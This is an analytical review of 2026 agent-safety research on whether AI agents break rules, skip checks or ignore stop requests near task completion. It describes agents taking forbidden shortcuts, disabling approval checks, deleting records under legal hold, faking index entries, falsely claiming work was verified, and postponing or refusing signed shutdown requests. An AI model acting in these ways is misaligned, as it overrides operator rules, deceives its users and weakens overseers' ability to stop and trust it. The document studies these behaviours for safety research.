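Suppose the person who has to approve the release is on holiday, and the operator has told the agent to keep going until the new version is live. At step 37, the agent still has the approval rule in its context window but can't both follow it and finish. If it deploys anyway, the missing approver and the instruction to keep going may fully explain the violation. In that case, having only four steps left would have no effect, and the agent would break the rule just as readily if it met the same obstacle at step 5.

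Several experiments test this explanation by blocking the permitted route, or by adding pressure to finish, while leaving the rest of the task alone.

### Blocking the permitted route

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared two versions of the same seven short tasks. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is running out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down the team's services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team, which requires approval from the finance department. The official procedure works in the ordinary version, but in the blocked version the official tools still run and can't complete the task.

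Ten models attempted each version of each task three times. They took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 ordinary runs (1.9%) and 37 of 210 blocked runs (17.6%), although a later review suggests that two of the 37 were scoring errors. When the official procedure was open, telling the agents that success was critical did not change the rate.

Agents also seem to take shortcuts because the shortcuts help with the task. In two further versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, agents used it in about 8% of runs when it was useful for the task but in under 1% when it wasn't.

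An obstacle alone doesn't make most agents break a rule, and models differ widely. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts across all versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In one blocked run of the credit task, GPT-5.5 stopped after reporting that the team was still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 faced the same shortfall, moved 500 credits from the other team, and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

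### Telling agents not to stop

Many operators instruct agents to continue until a task is complete. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, published in November 2026, Lee and colleagues tested how such instructions affect agents when the rules make the task impossible. In one of their three tasks, which closely resembles the release example, the agent has to deploy version 4.2.0 of a program, but the release manager hasn't issued the required approval token. In another, the agent has to shrink a store of records below a size limit, which it can do only by deleting records under a legal hold. In the third, a partner company wants a customer list that includes people whose details the privacy policy doesn't allow to be shared.

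To add persistence, the researchers included a sentence in the request telling the agent to see the task through. Whenever the agent tried to stop before reaching the goal, the harness prompted it to continue, up to six times. Violations rose from 38.9% to 68.8% of 144 runs across three open-weight models, and from zero to 27.1% of 48 runs in GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model.

| Violations by task | Open models, no added persistence | Open models, added persistence | GPT-5.6 Luna, no added persistence | GPT-5.6 Luna, added persistence |
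|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting held records | 18.8% | 56.2% | 0% | 68.8% |
| Releasing without approval | 66.7% | 97.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing the full customer list | 31.2% | 52.1% | 0% | 12.5% |

GPT-5.6 Luna never deployed without approval, but it broke the rules in 11 of 16 attempts to shrink the record store. A single violation rate per model hides this difference, and with only 16 runs per task, it's hard to say what caused it.

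Some of the violations took ingenuity. In the release task, agents turned off the approval check, although according to the settings file only the release manager may change whether it applies. In the records task, an agent deleted protected files and then put made-up entries back into the index so that the records still appeared to exist.

The harness already contained an instruction to keep working until the task was complete, and the researchers left it in place in every run. Their comparison therefore shows the effect of extra pressure, not the combined effect of all such instructions. Operators also have a good reason to add the extra pressure, since the same additions raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9% on a set of hard optimisation problems.

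The same research group's *Unfinished-Bench*, also from November 2026, is much larger, with twelve open models completing 13,968 runs across 97 scenarios. Its baseline is also cleaner, because the researchers removed the harness's completion instructions from the runs without persistence. The scenarios are set in seven invented organisations, including a hospital system, a university and a payments company. In most runs, the agent can meet the goal only by breaking a rule that its user has no authority to lift. The rule appears either in an internal document or in the user's request.

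Persistence raised violations of rules in documents from 32.2% to 43.6% on average, and violations of rules stated by the user from 4.7% to 8.5%. The source of the rule mattered more than the pressure. The approval rule in the release example is in a file, so it is the kind that was violated more often. In the category of scenarios that includes production releases awaiting approval, persistence raised violations from 28.6% to 50.9% when the rule was in a document, but only from zero to 1.8% when the user stated it.

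In 98.3% of the cases where an agent broke a documented rule under persistence, the rule had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used any of the organisation's work tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, read a sample of 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before acting. These agents hadn't lost the rule the way an agent does when compaction removes it.

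The judge also found that agents gave the user's goal as a reason in 83% of the sampled violations, the sentence about completing the task in 42%, and the approver's absence in 20%. A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice, but a separate set of runs gives better evidence that the instruction to continue matters. In those runs, the harness answered each attempt to stop with only a notice that the message was automatic. This gave the agent another turn without telling it to continue, and violations didn't differ significantly from the baseline in 23 of 24 comparisons.

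Part of the increase may still come from longer runs, which give agents more opportunities to break a rule. Persistence raised the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41, while runs with the bare notice had a median of 24.

The averages also combine two groups of models with very different violation rates. Without persistence, six models broke documented rules in at least half of their runs, and the other six did so in at most 6.2%. With persistence, gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in only 1.0%. In 2026, OpenAI reported related incidents in which persistent models went outside their limits when they couldn't complete a task within them.

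### Deadlines and other kinds of pressure

A deadline puts pressure on an agent without changing how much work remains. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) included six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own operation, offers of more power, and weaker oversight.

Each of the 979 scenarios gives the agent a safe tool and a forbidden one. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the underlying system, so there is nothing for it to fix. The forbidden tool would finish the task, but the instructions warn of serious harm from using it. The agent first works without added pressure, then receives up to 12 messages that become steadily more insistent and come from increasingly senior people. The run ends if the agent uses the forbidden tool.

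Across 12 models that are now old, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of runs before any pressure message and in 46.9% by the end. The final rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly, the models said in over 99% of cases that the tool wasn't allowed, so ignorance of the rule can't explain these rates.

| Kind of pressure | Runs in which agents used the forbidden tool |
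|---|---|
| Money | 49.0% |
| Weaker oversight | 48.2% |
| Scarce resources | 48.2% |
| Time | 46.4% |
| Threats to the agent | 45.3% |
| Offers of more power | 42.8% |

Time pressure was about as effective as the other kinds, but it included more than a deadline. On the researchers' scale, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour away. The messages also describe greater losses from delay, more urgent orders, extra resources and closer monitoring, so the 46.4% doesn't isolate the effect of a closer deadline.

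These influences can be hard to separate, as one published example shows. An agent auditing a security system first learns that it has about seven weeks left and that unauthorised actions have a 60% chance of detection. By a later message, it has 96 hours left and the chance of detection has fallen to about 9%. The agent mentions both the deadline and the lower chance of detection before it uses a forbidden tool.

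The increase from 18.6% to 46.9% also combines the effect of pressure with that of extra turns, since each message gives the agent up to 12 more. Some agents might have used the forbidden tool eventually without any pressure. The violation hazard, which is the chance that an agent that has not yet violated does so at a given message, is more informative than the running total. The published results allow an estimate for GPT-4o, which on average took longest to use the forbidden tool. Its hazard was about 11% at the first pressure message and between 2% and 6% at each later one, with no steady rise.

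Stronger pressure may still have had an effect. The scenarios in which GPT-4o gave way most easily ended early, so the later rounds contained those in which it resisted most. The figures also pool all six kinds of pressure. But they show that a rising total isn't evidence that agents become more likely to break a rule as a deadline approaches.

Once the agent in this benchmark has collected the information it needs, it stays one successful tool call away from finishing the task, however many messages arrive. A decrease in the remaining work therefore can't explain the later violations, which helps separate the effect of pressure from that of nearness.

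In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (March 2026), Jiang and Tang proposed the term "agentic pressure" for the tension that builds when an agent finds it can't reach its goal within the rules. For example, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane, but finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late. It books a flight as an exception when the task stresses urgency, but refuses when it doesn't.

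Jiang and Tang adapted 1,000 cases from tests of travel planning, web browsing and tool use, along with some medical scenarios. Under high pressure, the average share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while the share of goals it reached rose from 0.609 to 0.690. They conclude that capable agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fit it less well, because the share of rules it followed fell from 0.692 to 0.468 and it also reached fewer goals.

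An earlier part of the study lengthened the travel-planning task from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50 and gave the agent no corrective feedback. Agents satisfied fewer constraints, which the researchers attribute to accumulating pressure. But a longer task also gives the agent more text to track, more to plan and more chances to make mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about pressure and can't separate its effect from that of task length. Some of the constraints also had little to do with safety, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice.

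### Obstacles at the last gate

Approvals, signatures and final tests tend to come late in a task because the work has to exist first. If these are also the safeguards most likely to block an agent, violations will be more common near completion even if being close to finishing has no effect.

A rough calculation shows how large this difference could be. Suppose an agent violates 1.9% of open safeguards and 17.6% of blocked ones, as in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, and that these rates are the same at every point in a run. Suppose also that 10% of early safeguards are blocked and 50% of late ones, which are invented figures. The violation rates would then be

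$$\text{early: } 0.9 \times 1.9\% + 0.1 \times 17.6\% \approx 3.5\%,$$

$$\text{late: } 0.5 \times 1.9\% + 0.5 \times 17.6\% \approx 9.8\%.$$

Late safeguards would have nearly three times as many violations as early ones. Sorting the violations only by their place in the run would make this difference look like a goal gradient.

The tests of persistence have this problem built in. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the best result an agent can achieve within the rules falls slightly short of the goal. A careful agent stops only after doing everything it is allowed to do. The harness then prompts it to continue, when little remains except the forbidden part.

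In one of these runs, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had one. The agent tried to sign in another person's name, but the tool rejected the signature. The agent then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second message telling it to continue, it paid the grant through an exception meant for payments that a bank has returned. The missing signature, the repeated instruction and the fact that only the payment was left could each have contributed to the violation. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the same model kept to it through all six messages.

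Nearness to completion can't explain why violations rose in these experiments, because the runs with and without persistence used the same tasks and obstacles. It could still make the pressure more effective. An agent might ignore an instruction to continue when half the job remains but follow it when only one payment is left. Researchers could test this by putting the same missing signature early in some tasks and late in others, with an equally strong instruction to continue, but none of these five studies did.

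### When in the run agents broke the rules

Records of when each violation happened would help, but these studies report little about timing.

| Study | Could the agent finish within the rules? | What the results show about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | No | Nothing, because scoring uses only the final state |
| *Unfinished-Bench* | No, wherever a rule applied | Whether the violation came before the first message to continue |
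| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Yes, except in the blocked version | Whether the agent tried the official procedure first |
| Sehwag and colleagues | No | How many pressure messages the agent had received |
| Jiang and Tang | In some cases | An average over all steps |

*Unfinished-Bench* comes closest to recording when violations happened. In half of the 439 pairs of runs where the agent broke the rule only with persistence, it did so before receiving any message to continue, so the instructions at the start were enough. This share varied between models. For documented rules, DeepSeek V4 Pro had received at least one message to continue before breaking the rule in 15 of its 19 pairs, while Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next had received none in 13 of its 20.

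A violation before the first message must have happened before the agent first tried to stop. We can't tell from this how much work remained, since an agent could use the forbidden option on its fifth tool call or its thirtieth.

In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' study, AI models reviewed the records of the 86 shortcuts and confirmed 83 as attempts to complete the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first, which fits the idea that obstacles lead to shortcuts. A shortcut taken in response to an obstacle comes after an official attempt almost by definition, so a late shortcut is weak evidence that nearness to completion caused it.

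Jiang and Tang checked the rules at every step, but their score removes the timing. If a run has $T$ steps and the agent satisfies a share $a_t$ of the applicable rules at step $t$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t.$$

In a 40-step run, breaking the only applicable rule at a step lowers the score by one-fortieth, whether at step 3 or step 38. The average therefore can't show whether violations cluster near the end, though the checks behind it could.

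### Safeguards that only cause delay

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that an agent can't finish within the rules, so we can learn little from it about safeguards that only delay success. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues have the best evidence on tasks that can be finished within the rules. Several of their tasks involve time limits, such as submitting a computing job before a deadline or completing an analysis before its machine shuts down. But agents took the forbidden shortcut in only 1.9% of ordinary runs, and emphasising the stakes didn't raise that rate. This suggests that pressure has little effect when the permitted route works. However, the tasks were short, and the study didn't vary the deadlines or test the repeated instructions to continue that had large effects on impossible tasks.

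Jiang and Tang used both possible and impossible tasks but report a single average for both. *Unfinished-Bench* includes runs that agents could finish without breaking a rule, but only because the rule was removed, and none of those runs included an instruction to persist. Neither study shows whether an agent told not to stop would skip a backup or a test that it had plenty of time to complete.

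## Weaker checking when work looks finished

The last safeguard in most tasks is a check of the result, such as the release agent's check of the live site at step 39. If the tests passed earlier and the home page loads, the agent may take only a quick look or skip the check. That could happen even if the agent faces no obstacle or deadline and remembers its rules.

Work can look more or less finished than it is. A program that lacks a whole feature can look complete, and a single error message can make a nearly correct program look broken. Two recent studies gave models false signs that work was finished.

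### Inheriting someone else's work

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents handle another agent's nearly finished work. They had three inexpensive models attempt a set of tasks and kept 198 attempts that the models had submitted as complete but that still failed hidden tests. Five other models then tried the same tasks, both from the original files and from the files an earlier model had left. The request was the same each time and did not mention an earlier attempt.

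Most of the tasks involved changing a software project. In these tasks, the typical inherited version already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, yet every model did much worse starting from that version than from a clean start.

| Model | Success from a clean start | Success from inherited work | Steps, relative to a clean start | Failed runs that left exactly the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
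| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 0.70 | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 0.57 | 78.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 1.02 | 58.9% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 0.56 | 88.2% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 0.84 | 72.0% |

The agents inspected the inherited changes in every run and never discarded them to start over. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the changes, ran the project's own tests, which all passed, and submitted the work without editing any files. The work failed eleven hidden tests, all of which the same model had passed from a clean start. The model's final message stated that it had implemented the feature.

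The researchers call this acceptance bias, because the agents relied on the inherited work to decide what was left to do instead of checking it against the request. For example, the earlier model had left some files unchanged that it probably should have changed. Agents changed at least one of these files in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs from a clean start, but in only 6.7% to 15.0% of runs from inherited work, even though they often opened the files.

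Because the request, the tests and the budget stayed the same, this is strong evidence that inheriting flawed work hurts performance, but weaker evidence that agents check less. Most of the code already existed, so an agent could take fewer steps just because it had less to write. GPT-6-Sol took about as many steps as it did from a clean start and still lost 32 points. In 11 of 30 sampled failures, it identified the fault in the inherited work and tried to repair it, so weak checking doesn't explain those failures.

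The experiment also didn't test the same faults in work that looked unfinished, so we can't tell whether the finished look misled the agents or whether they would struggle with any flawed code.

### Telling a judge that the work is complete

Developers often have a second model judge an agent's work. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether a false hint changes the verdict of such a judge, even when the judge has tools to investigate. They recorded each judge's verdict without a hint, then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

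In one of their examples, an agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it made up tables with 12 rows and analysed those instead. Without a hint, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a hint that the work was complete, it made 11 tool calls, never queried the real tables and gave a rating of 95%.

The overall results fit the idea of weaker checking less well. False hints reversed 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's, with two open-weight judges in between. Brown and colleagues had a panel of models classify the harmful reversals, and the panel attributed only 23% of them to less searching, or 11% for the two Claude judges. More often, the Claude judges gathered the evidence, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert anyway. They were also somewhat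 more likely to reverse a correct verdict when they had investigated longer.

A false "incomplete" did more damage than a false "complete" on four of the five sets of tasks. If the appearance of completion made judges careless, we would expect the opposite.

| Work that the judge assessed | Correct verdicts reversed by a false "complete" | Correct verdicts reversed by a false "incomplete" |
|---|---|---|
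| Databases | 34% | 61% |
| Files | 18% | 50% |
| Web research | 14% | 53% |
| Command-line tasks | 5% | 28% |
| Software repair | 36% | 21% |

This looks more like deference to an expert than relaxed checking. In the exception, software repairs, Brown and colleagues suggest that the records often contained passing tests, which may have made it harder to persuade a judge that the work had failed. A passing test is also a sign of completion, so looking finished may matter more there.

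Hints could also lead to better checking. Some led the judge to correct a wrong verdict, and in about a third of those cases it ran a decisive check it had skipped the first time.

### How far the coffee card carries over

Both experiments resemble the coffee card with two free stamps, which made customers feel closer to the reward without changing how many coffees they had to buy. The experiment with judges is the closer match, because the hint didn't change the work they had to assess. But the hint was an expert's opinion, and the judges were assessing someone else's progress. In the experiment with inherited projects, much of the progress was real, so the agents had less left to do.

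The bigger difference is that café customers had to buy all ten coffees to get the free one, even though they bought them faster near the end, whereas a coding agent can declare a task complete at any time. In these tests, its work was graded only afterwards. The coffee card therefore gives some reason to expect faster work when the end seems close, but no reason to expect an agent to stop before the work is done.

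### Reports that everything passed

Agents often claim to have completed checks that should have caught a fault. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, reviewed the 45 tasks that one agent failed on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. The agent was the model Kimi K3 in a harness called openJiuwen. It ended 35 of the failed runs with a final report, and in all 35 it said it had verified every requirement.

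The agent passed the other 18 tasks and may well have claimed full verification in those too. If it did so in all of them, 35 of its 53 such claims were false, or about two-thirds, rather than 35 of 45. That would be a poor record, but it covers only one pairing of model and harness.

The agent had checked its work before at least some of these reports. In one task, it had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference image exactly. It didn't have the reference, so it built its own model of the console and compared the two outputs. Its repairs removed most of the mismatch. The agent then compared frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the design, found no difference and reported a perfect match. When the harness prompted it to check every requirement again, it spent seven more turns relying on the same comparison. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

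The researchers blame the lack of an acceptance criterion, because agents can't see the tests that will decide whether they pass and have to invent their own. This probably explains many of the failures, but the same model, in another harness, fixed the remaining fault in the console and passed, so a good check was possible. The closest cases to careless checking are three of the 35 runs, in which the agent noticed a discrepancy but attributed it to something else, such as a bug in its own test program.

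Developers run into false reports in everyday work too. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to an agent's actions. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, typically by claiming success too early. For example, an agent might say that a deployment had worked, and the developer's next message would show that it hadn't.

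That percentage is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents' reports are false. It also leaves out false reports that developers missed or fixed without complaining. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints of all kinds became less frequent per message. But Tang and colleagues found no significant growth when they analyzed agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately. Command-line agents had a higher share of such complaints and became more common in the data, which may explain some of the increase.

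### Checks skipped from the beginning

The evidence on earlier checks, which comes from few models, doesn't show that agents are more careful while the work is obviously unfinished. We would expect them to be if they skipped checks because the work looked finished.

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review whole coding sessions with simulated users. Several of them work for Explyt, which has its own coding agent. Their detailed report on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview covers 32 sessions. In at least 15, the reviewer found that the agent had skipped or merged required steps, started work before getting approval, or continued past a required stopping point. Many of these violations came early. For instance, the agent edited files when it was only supposed to survey the project, and once jumped from step 2 to step 8.

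In 13 sessions, the same agent also ended by overstating its validation or giving no proper evidence for it, sometimes claiming success after a check had explicitly failed. The report doesn't give the number of opportunities for violations at each stage, so we can't say whether the agent's violation rate per opportunity was higher late in a session.

One of Shin's tests, part of a benchmark called BS-Bench, asked agents to open 50 files one at a time, although they also had a tool that could process all the files as a batch. Agents often abandoned the procedure as soon as they started, when the work could hardly have looked finished. With the plainest wording of the request, none of the six models followed the procedure in any session. Telling the models that the deadline was tomorrow raised compliance in all six, and to 100% in three, the opposite of what one would expect if time pressure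 caused the shortcuts.

An easy shortcut explains part of this, since compliance rose from 0% to 75% when Shin removed the batch tool. But in another task that had no such tool, models analysed personal data without masking it first in 96% of sessions. They did write down a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions. Shin attributes this difference to training that rewards the text a model produces, where a written reason is visible but the order of the steps isn't.

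Shin also offers a proof that training on text alone makes this gap between promises and actions inevitable. It compares two ways of behaving, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, that produce equally good text, although only the second follows the procedure. If $R$ is the training reward and $U$ is the value to the user, then

$$R(\pi_1) = R(\pi_2) \quad \text{but} \quad U(\pi_1) < U(\pi_2).$$

This shows that the reward gives a model no reason to either follow or break the procedure, so something else has to favor the shortcut, such as a penalty for long runs.

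### When skipping a check is reasonable

Some skipped checks wouldn't have changed the outcome. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and looks for violations in its trajectory. In the paper's main example, an airline customer with seven reservations asks an agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels two, tells the customer they are cancelled, and never looks the reservations up again. The run got full marks on the benchmark because both cancellations had gone through.

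No written rule required the missing check, but AgentPex flagged it because the tool had predicted a sensible plan for the task that included the check. The omission resembles how people forget a step after reaching their main goal, though the agent may have had no reason to doubt the cancellations.

Whether a check is worth doing depends on how likely a fault is. Suppose the work contains a fault with probability $p$, the check leads to a repair with probability $s$ if there is one, an unrepaired fault costs $L$, and the check costs $c$. The check is worthwhile when

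$$p\,s\,L > c.$$

With $s = 0.8$, $L = 100$ and $c = 2$, the check is worth doing if 10% of such work is faulty (8 is more than 2), but not if only 1% is (0.8 is less than 2). Work that looks finished is usually more likely to be correct, so an agent can sensibly check it less. The *SWE-Residual* agents were in an unusual position because the researchers had kept only faulty work. Accepting inherited work would do less harm in a company where most of it was sound.

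The same formula shows how a reward based only on outcomes could make an agent too careless. Such a reward encourages checks that turn a failure into a success, but gives nothing for confirming correct work or for finding a fault that the grader ignores. The agent may also lose less from a fault in training than its user would in practice. If the agent loses only 10 points for a fault, the check isn't worth doing for the agent even when 10% of the work is faulty, although the user would still want it. These effects would weaken checks throughout a task, not just near the end.

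### Faults that reach the last check

An agent can make a false claim of completion only when it says it has finished, so we can infer little about the cause from the fact that the claim comes near the end. A final check may also find fewer faults than an earlier one, even if the agent is equally careful, because the faults that are easiest to find are already gone.

Suppose a program has 100 faults, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each check finds 90% of the remaining easy faults and 10% of the remaining hard ones. The first check finds 45 easy faults and 5 hard ones, or 50% of the total. That leaves 5 easy faults and 45 hard ones, of which an identical second check would find about 9, or 18%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a check's success rate can fall by almost two-thirds without any loss of care.

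Agents that inherit work face a strong version of this problem because an earlier model has already missed or left the remaining faults. Noticing a fault can also be harder than avoiding it. When the five models started from scratch, they passed 72.8% to 88.4% of the tests that the inherited work failed, so they could usually write the missing parts. When they started from the inherited work, they passed only 14.4% to 47.7% of the same tests. The researchers cite earlier findings that language models are better at correcting a mistake once they know where it is than at finding it themselves.

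An agent may also settle on a bad test long before it finishes. If the release agent misses a broken payment page at step 39, it might be because the tests it wrote at step 20 didn't cover that page.

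## Responses to stop requests at different points in a task

Stop requests can arrive at any point in a task, unlike approvals or backups, which belong at particular steps, so they are a good way to compare how agents behave early and late. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, comes closest to directly testing the effect of nearness to completion.

### How the test works

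Each test starts from a recorded trajectory,

$$\Gamma = (p, m_1, \ldots, m_n),$$

where $p$ contains the instructions and the task, and each $m_i$ is a later message, such as an agent's reply or a tool result. The researchers choose a relative position $\tau$ between 0 and 1, cut the recording there and keep the part before the cut. They then insert a stop request and ask a model to respond, as if it had been doing the work. With this technique, prefix replay, they can put a request anywhere without running the task again. In the 40-step release, $\tau = 0.9$ would put it at about step 36, just before the approval.

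An agent has good reason to doubt a message telling it to stop, since attackers can plant fake instructions in the files it reads. The researchers therefore signed every stop request cryptographically and gave the agent a command for checking the signature. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or check the signature and then decide. Giving the stop command counted as compliance, whether or not the agent had checked the signature. Postponing, refusing or trying to continue the task counted as non-compliance, and an empty or garbled reply counted as neither.

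The researchers tested six requests: a plain "stop now", an order from a human overseer, an emergency elsewhere in the company, a scheduled shutdown, a cancellation of the task, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget. They took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three datasets: SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and a coding agent). With seven models and ten positions, the total was $7 \times 150 \times 6 \times 10 = 63{,}000$ evaluations.

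### Three datasets, three patterns

Agents rarely disobeyed, with non-compliance rates of 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. On SWE-bench the rate rose unevenly from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%, and on SWE-chat it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. The table gives the percentage of non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench separately for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 27B.

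| Position of the request | SWE-bench, all models | SWE-bench, DeepSeek | Terminal-Bench, all models | Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek | Terminal-Bench, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 21.6 |
| 10–20% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| 20–30% | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 14.8 |
| 30–40% | 0.7 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| 40–50% | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| 50–60% | 0.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 10.7 | 11.5 |
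| 60–70% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| 70–80% | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 6.2 |
| 80–90% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| 90–100% | 1.2 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 8.7 | 2.9 |

DeepSeek alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the rise on SWE-bench. Its non-compliance rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%, but each tenth had only about 300 replies, so the increase was from 5 non-compliant replies to 18.

DeepSeek also disobeyed stop requests more often later in Terminal-Bench tasks, but the timing doesn't fit an effect of nearness to completion well. Its rate passed 10% before the 40% mark and then stayed between about 9% and 12%. If nearness were the cause, we would expect most of the increase to come toward the end.

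The average on SWE-chat held steady, but the models also differed from one another. DeepSeek's rate of non-compliant replies rose from 1.1% to 3.0% and Kimi K3's from 1.1% to 2.8%, while Qwen's fell from 6.3% to 4.4%. The other four models had no non-compliant replies. The SWE-chat requests all came between 10% and 90% of the way through a task, so none tested the final 10%, where any effect of being near completion should be strongest.

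### Agents that said they were nearly finished

A separate model labeled each non-compliant reply with a single stated reason. "Nearly finished" accounted for 14.4% of these replies on SWE-bench (about 24), 5.4% on Terminal-Bench (about 40) and 8.0% on SWE-chat (about 22). In one, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine but postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

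On SWE-bench, agents never gave being nearly finished as a reason for ignoring a request in the first 40% of a recording, and they gave it most often in the last fifth. This pattern doesn't show that nearness to completion makes agents more likely to ignore requests, because an agent can plausibly say it is nearly finished only when it is. The reason would appear late even if agents were equally likely to ignore a request at every point. A stated reason may also differ from what caused the choice.

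Most of the rise on SWE-bench came from agents that continued working without giving a reason. Their share of all replies grew by about 0.7 percentage points from the first tenth of the task to the last, compared with 0.2 points for agents that gave "nearly finished" as their reason.

There is better evidence that the task itself matters. In all three datasets, non-compliance was lowest for the request that cancelled the task, as one would expect if agents continue in order to finish something useful. But the six requests differed in several ways at once, so this comparison is only suggestive.

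Some non-compliance looks more like a mistake than resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies with a usable label, the agent accepted the order to stop and didn't ask for more time or mention unfinished work, but gave the command for postponing.

### How suspicion can hide a nearness effect

On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave for not complying with a stop request was that it seemed suspicious, at 38.6% of non-compliant replies. Most of these replies came from Qwen, and few of them used the signature check. Replies that gave this reason fell from 2.8% of all replies in the first tenth of the task to 0.3% in the last tenth, and Qwen's overall decline in non-compliance largely follows this fall.

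A fall in suspicion could hide an increase in non-compliance for other reasons. In a hypothetical case, non-compliance due to suspicion falls from 6% early in a task to 1% late, while nearness to completion raises other non-compliance from 1% to 4%. Total non-compliance would then fall from 7% to 5%. The published breakdown allows a rough version of the same calculation.

Excluding the suspicious replies, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench starts at 1.1%, rises to about 3.5% just past the middle and falls to 1.6% in the last tenth. So suspicion explains the high rate at the start but not the drop in the second half. The rate may drop because the agent had already done the real work by then in many of the recorded runs and had little to gain by continuing. Excluding the suspicious replies is also an imperfect correction, because we don't know how an agent that dismissed a request as fake would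 have responded if it had believed the request.

Suspicion of a stop request is sometimes justified. In a separate test without signatures, Biyani and colleagues planted 32 fake stop requests per model in files and query results. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them and Qwen for none.

The researchers had also run the six genuine requests without any signature check, using one position per task and request. In those runs, non-compliance rose unevenly on both benchmarks, from 2.3% to 10.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.8% to 22.9% on Terminal-Bench. Qwen's trend on Terminal-Bench reversed, and its non-compliance rose from 35.5% to 60.0%. These results look more like a nearness effect than the main results do, but each model had only about 30 replies in each tenth. Replies that registered no decision also counted as non-compliant in these runs, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those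 in the main results.

### What else changes with position

The position $\tau$ measures progress through a recording, not work completed. At 90%, a 10-message recording has one message left and a 60-message recording has six. On the two benchmarks, each model had its own recording of the task, so the same $\tau$ could fall at different stages of the work.

A later stop request also comes after a longer history, so an agent might lose track of the instructions at the beginning on how to respond to one, as agents sometimes do with other rules. On Terminal-Bench, the share of agents that verified the signature fell from 52.8% in the first tenth of the task to 36.4% in the last. This could be because agents lost track of the instructions, or because they found later requests more believable and saw less need to check.

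The tests may also look more realistic later in a session. Two other models estimated the probability that each SWE-chat transcript came from an evaluation, and their average estimate fell from 0.85 for early requests to 0.74 for late ones. If agents behave better when they recognise a test, this could raise non-compliance late in a session. But the estimates didn't come from the agents, so they don't show what the agents themselves recognised.

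Replay also has limits. The harness blocked any further work on the task, so the test couldn't show what an agent would do after ignoring a stop request, or whether an agent that complied would stay stopped. On SWE-chat, the replayed history could also come from a different model than the one being tested.

A stop request also ends the task, so the results may not carry over to safeguards that only cause delay, such as a backup.

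### Halting a short server check

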